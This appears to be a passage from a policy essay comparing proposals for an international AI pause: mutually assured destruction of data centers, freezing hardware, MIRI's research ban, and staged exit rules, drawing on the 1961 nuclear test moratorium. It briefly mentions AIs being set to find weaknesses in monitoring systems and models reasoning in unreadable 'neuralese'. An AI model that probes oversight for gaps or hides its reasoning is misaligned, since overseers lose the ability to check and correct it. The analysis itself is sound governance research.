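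The additional compute of the later 2030s would hardly matter if even a small part of the explosion were unavoidable waiting. Suppose a tenth of a year-long explosion consists of steps that more chips can't shorten. The explosion would take about 50 days if the rest ran 25 times faster, and about 37 days if it ran 600 times faster. An explosion of five to seven weeks would still be extremely dangerous, but governments would have time to notice it and act.

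### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction to deal with this problem. The United States would build nearly all its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centers.

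In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo says the deal is meant to make progress reversible. If it failed, countries would lose the compute they had built since it began and would race at about the old speed. Because the data centers would be in third countries, he hopes destroying them would kill no one and start no war.

The first of Forethought's three objections is that countries might detect a violation too late. If an intelligence explosion takes hours or days, the cheater could finish it, or copy its models and methods elsewhere, before losing its data centers. Disclosures every two weeks would be too slow, so monitoring would have to be continuous. The cheater could also set millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system. Forethought would build safeguards into AIs worldwide to prevent this. A reader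 of Forethought's critique thought that good enough verification would solve most of these problems, and questioned how fast a cheater could gain a decisive advantage.

Forethought also doubts that a country could destroy the data centers quickly enough. The cheater might disrupt its rival's forces, fly in troops to defend the sites, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in the chips. A ban on military forces near a country's own data centers would help. The plan gets harder with a third power, because if Europe caught up and placed some of its data centers within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

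The objection that most concerns Forethought is that a country might choose not to attack a rival that cheats on the pause. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but here that fear would protect the cheater. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, while it could keep them by joining the race instead. The cheater could also rebuild quickly unless its chip factories and robots were destroyed too, and by then these might make up most of the economy.

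China would have another reason to hesitate. In the plan's scenario for 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the United States. Each country also keeps some older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in the proportions that existed before the deal. After mutual destruction, these chips would leave China with only a tenth as much compute as the United States.

The end of the nuclear moratorium supports this last objection. Kennedy knew for certain that the Soviet Union had resumed testing, and he responded by offering a partial ban and then resuming American tests. Matching a rival was politically much easier than punishing it would have been. Plan A requires leaders to punish a violation even if this does enormous harm to their own country, perhaps on the same day and on weaker evidence than Kennedy had.

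*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the evidence for an intelligence explosion with the evidence for a missile attack. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but the sign of an intelligence explosion might be a judgment by experts who often disagree. A country could also use the mechanism for other purposes. For example, China might gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes without destroying chips. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a promising but risky way for AI to keep learning on the job, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it.

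Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thought that publishing research and threatening mutual destruction would improve on the present, even if governments had to work out the rest case by case. That may be true while the deal lasts, but it doesn't address whether anyone would carry out the threat. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls the criticisms by Forethought's Tom Davidson and others constructive.

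Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could destroy the data centers without human approval. People would then not need the will to order the destruction, but a false alarm would be much more dangerous. Even without automation, Friedman fears that vulnerable data centers would tempt countries to strike first or to act on a mistaken warning.

### Freezing hardware instead

Forethought's alternative reverses the plan by freezing data centers and chip factories while software improves slowly. Companies would use better methods as regulators approved them, so both chips and unused methods would accumulate less.

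This has a downside for safety. Companies with plenty of compute can use very large models that reason in words people can read, but with less compute they would be under pressure to get more from smaller models, perhaps by letting them reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Forethought considers this a serious drawback, though it thinks researchers will eventually have to learn how to align such models.

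Software is also easier to steal than a data center, so a hidden project could copy each improvement that the legal projects made. Forethought proposes improving security, favoring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software to run badly on any chips except those in the approved data centers. A reader of Forethought's critique objected that software progress is also less predictable. Someone might discover a method that learns from far less data, and governments would then have nothing as easy to count as chips.

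Forethought is unsure which path is safer, but it would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If slow software progress proved dangerous, countries could build more data centers, though this would take time. If they had already built the data centers and found that monitoring didn't work, they would have to destroy extremely valuable property. This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because nobody can take back a software method once others know it.

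A commenter on the release of Plan A proposed going further and destroying many existing chips, the factories, and the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. If the deal later failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate again. The commenter also doubted that officials could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, since they would have to judge a constant flow of papers before anyone understood their effects. Chips and factories, by contrast, are physical objects that governments can find and control.

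A Plan A co-author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind the legal projects. In a world without an AI industry, it might be the only project, and a few years of improvements in algorithms could bring it close to automating AI research. The commenter thought the secret project would probably be discovered and that most of its chips would wear out after about five years.

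### The MIRI agreement and its ban on research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people can build it safely. Besides the limits on training already described, their agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new method would be a sign of banned research.

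The authors give three reasons for restricting research:

- **Steady progress:** They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, until ordinary computers became dangerous.
- **Sudden progress:** The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Another discovery of that size could come with little warning.
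- **Other kinds of AI:** A completely different approach might need far less compute from the start.

If efficiency grew threefold a year, 16 chips could in five years do what nearly 3,900 can do today. At the newer estimate of sixfold, they could match about 124,000. A limit on chips alone would therefore fail fairly soon if research continued at its normal speed.

The agreement would let hardware accumulate, though, because countries could keep making chips and using them to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this would make breakout too quick, whereas a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still benefit from existing AI, and they rely on inspection and enforcement to prevent a breakout. Based on Heninger's argument about long bans, investors might lose interest in building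 chips if the halt lasted decades.

Scher and colleagues call a ban on research controversial and normally a bad idea, and would keep it as narrow as possible. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make compliance easier to check. In the discussion of Plan A, one of its authors worried that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI. Another participant asked what would happen if both governments learned of an extremely efficient method but kept it secret from everyone else. Each could then use it without the other knowing.

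The two plans treat research in opposite ways, which would affect what happens when they end. Under Plan A, everyone would know the banned methods, so many parties could start using them at once, but none would have a secret advantage. Under the MIRI agreement, fewer dangerous methods would exist, but a country that had cheated might be the only one to have them. Which outcome is worse depends on how well a ban on research can work. The Soviet laboratories of 1961 are poor evidence on that question because nobody had tried to stop their research.

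Some supporters of a full halt see Plan A as a possible route to one. Mowshowitz reports that Nate Soares of MIRI doubts the plan would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.

### Rules for ending a halt

Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions once there was a strong field of alignment research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods work, and controls on misuse. They might also require a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Besides these conditions for when to end a halt, countries need rules for how to end it.

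Staged resumption means raising the limits in steps. In the stored-jump model, a longer exit spreads the same jump over more years. If growth may exceed its old rate g by a share x, on a logarithmic scale, the exit has to last

T = J/(x·g).

The next table applies this to the earlier examples of a two-year pause and allows growth to run 25 percent above its old rate.

| What the pause stopped | Stored jump | Length of the exit |
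|---|---|---|
| Large runs only | 99-fold | 6.7 years |
| Large runs and research compute | 14-fold | 3.8 years |
| Large runs, research compute and chip growth | 2-fold | 1 year |

A two-year pause on only large training runs would need an exit lasting almost seven years. Nora Belrose doubted in 2023 that governments would stick to a careful schedule, and this one would be long. A stricter pause would make a short exit possible.

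Neither superpower tried staged resumption in 1961, so the events of that year don't show whether it works. The best nuclear evidence comes from 1964, when the Soviet Union could resume only underground and tested far less than in 1962. The burst of testing in 1961 and 1962 shows why companies would have to believe the schedule for staged resumption. American laboratories rushed partly because they expected another ban, and a company that expected the government to reverse course would likewise do as much training as each step allowed.

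Notice periods require a party to announce its withdrawal some time before it acts. Friedman recommends them, along with narrow first obligations, concessions that countries can reverse, and a third party to settle disputes. During the nuclear moratorium, the United States promised to announce any resumption in advance but did not say how far ahead. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice. Six months' notice would have given the United States about enough time to prepare atmospheric tests, if Kennedy had ordered them immediately. He might also have offered an atmospheric test ban before the first Soviet explosion, instead of after it in September.

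The Soviet government probably would not have honored such a rule. It wanted to frighten its opponents, and it had already promised not to test unless the West did. A notice period helps only if others can detect preparations, or if leaving without notice brings a penalty the country fears. In AI, auditors could refuse to approve a large job until the notice had run out, which would make a secret departure visible.

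Leaders could also agree in advance on events that would end a pause. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested using similar triggers to start a slowdown, such as a terrible pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz likes Buterin's idea but asks who would honor the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they once considered obvious.

The collapse of 1961 most strongly supports symmetric readiness, meaning that each side needs about the same time to resume. The Soviet Union had prepared a large series of atmospheric tests, while the United States had let its Pacific test organization fall apart. The Soviet Union would have gained much less from surprise if the United States had also been ready, and it could not have acted so quickly if neither side had been.

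Staying ready is easier in AI than it was for nuclear tests, because serving customers keeps chips and engineers at work. But two sides with large stocks of chips could both break out quickly, and whichever moved first would still gain an advantage. If both were unready, there would be more time to respond, but a small hidden project would matter more. The United States also has little reason to want equal readiness, because it would have to give up part of its lead to make the agreement safer to leave. Forethought fears that Plan A would bring China almost level in compute and algorithms, leaving China in a much stronger position if the deal failed.
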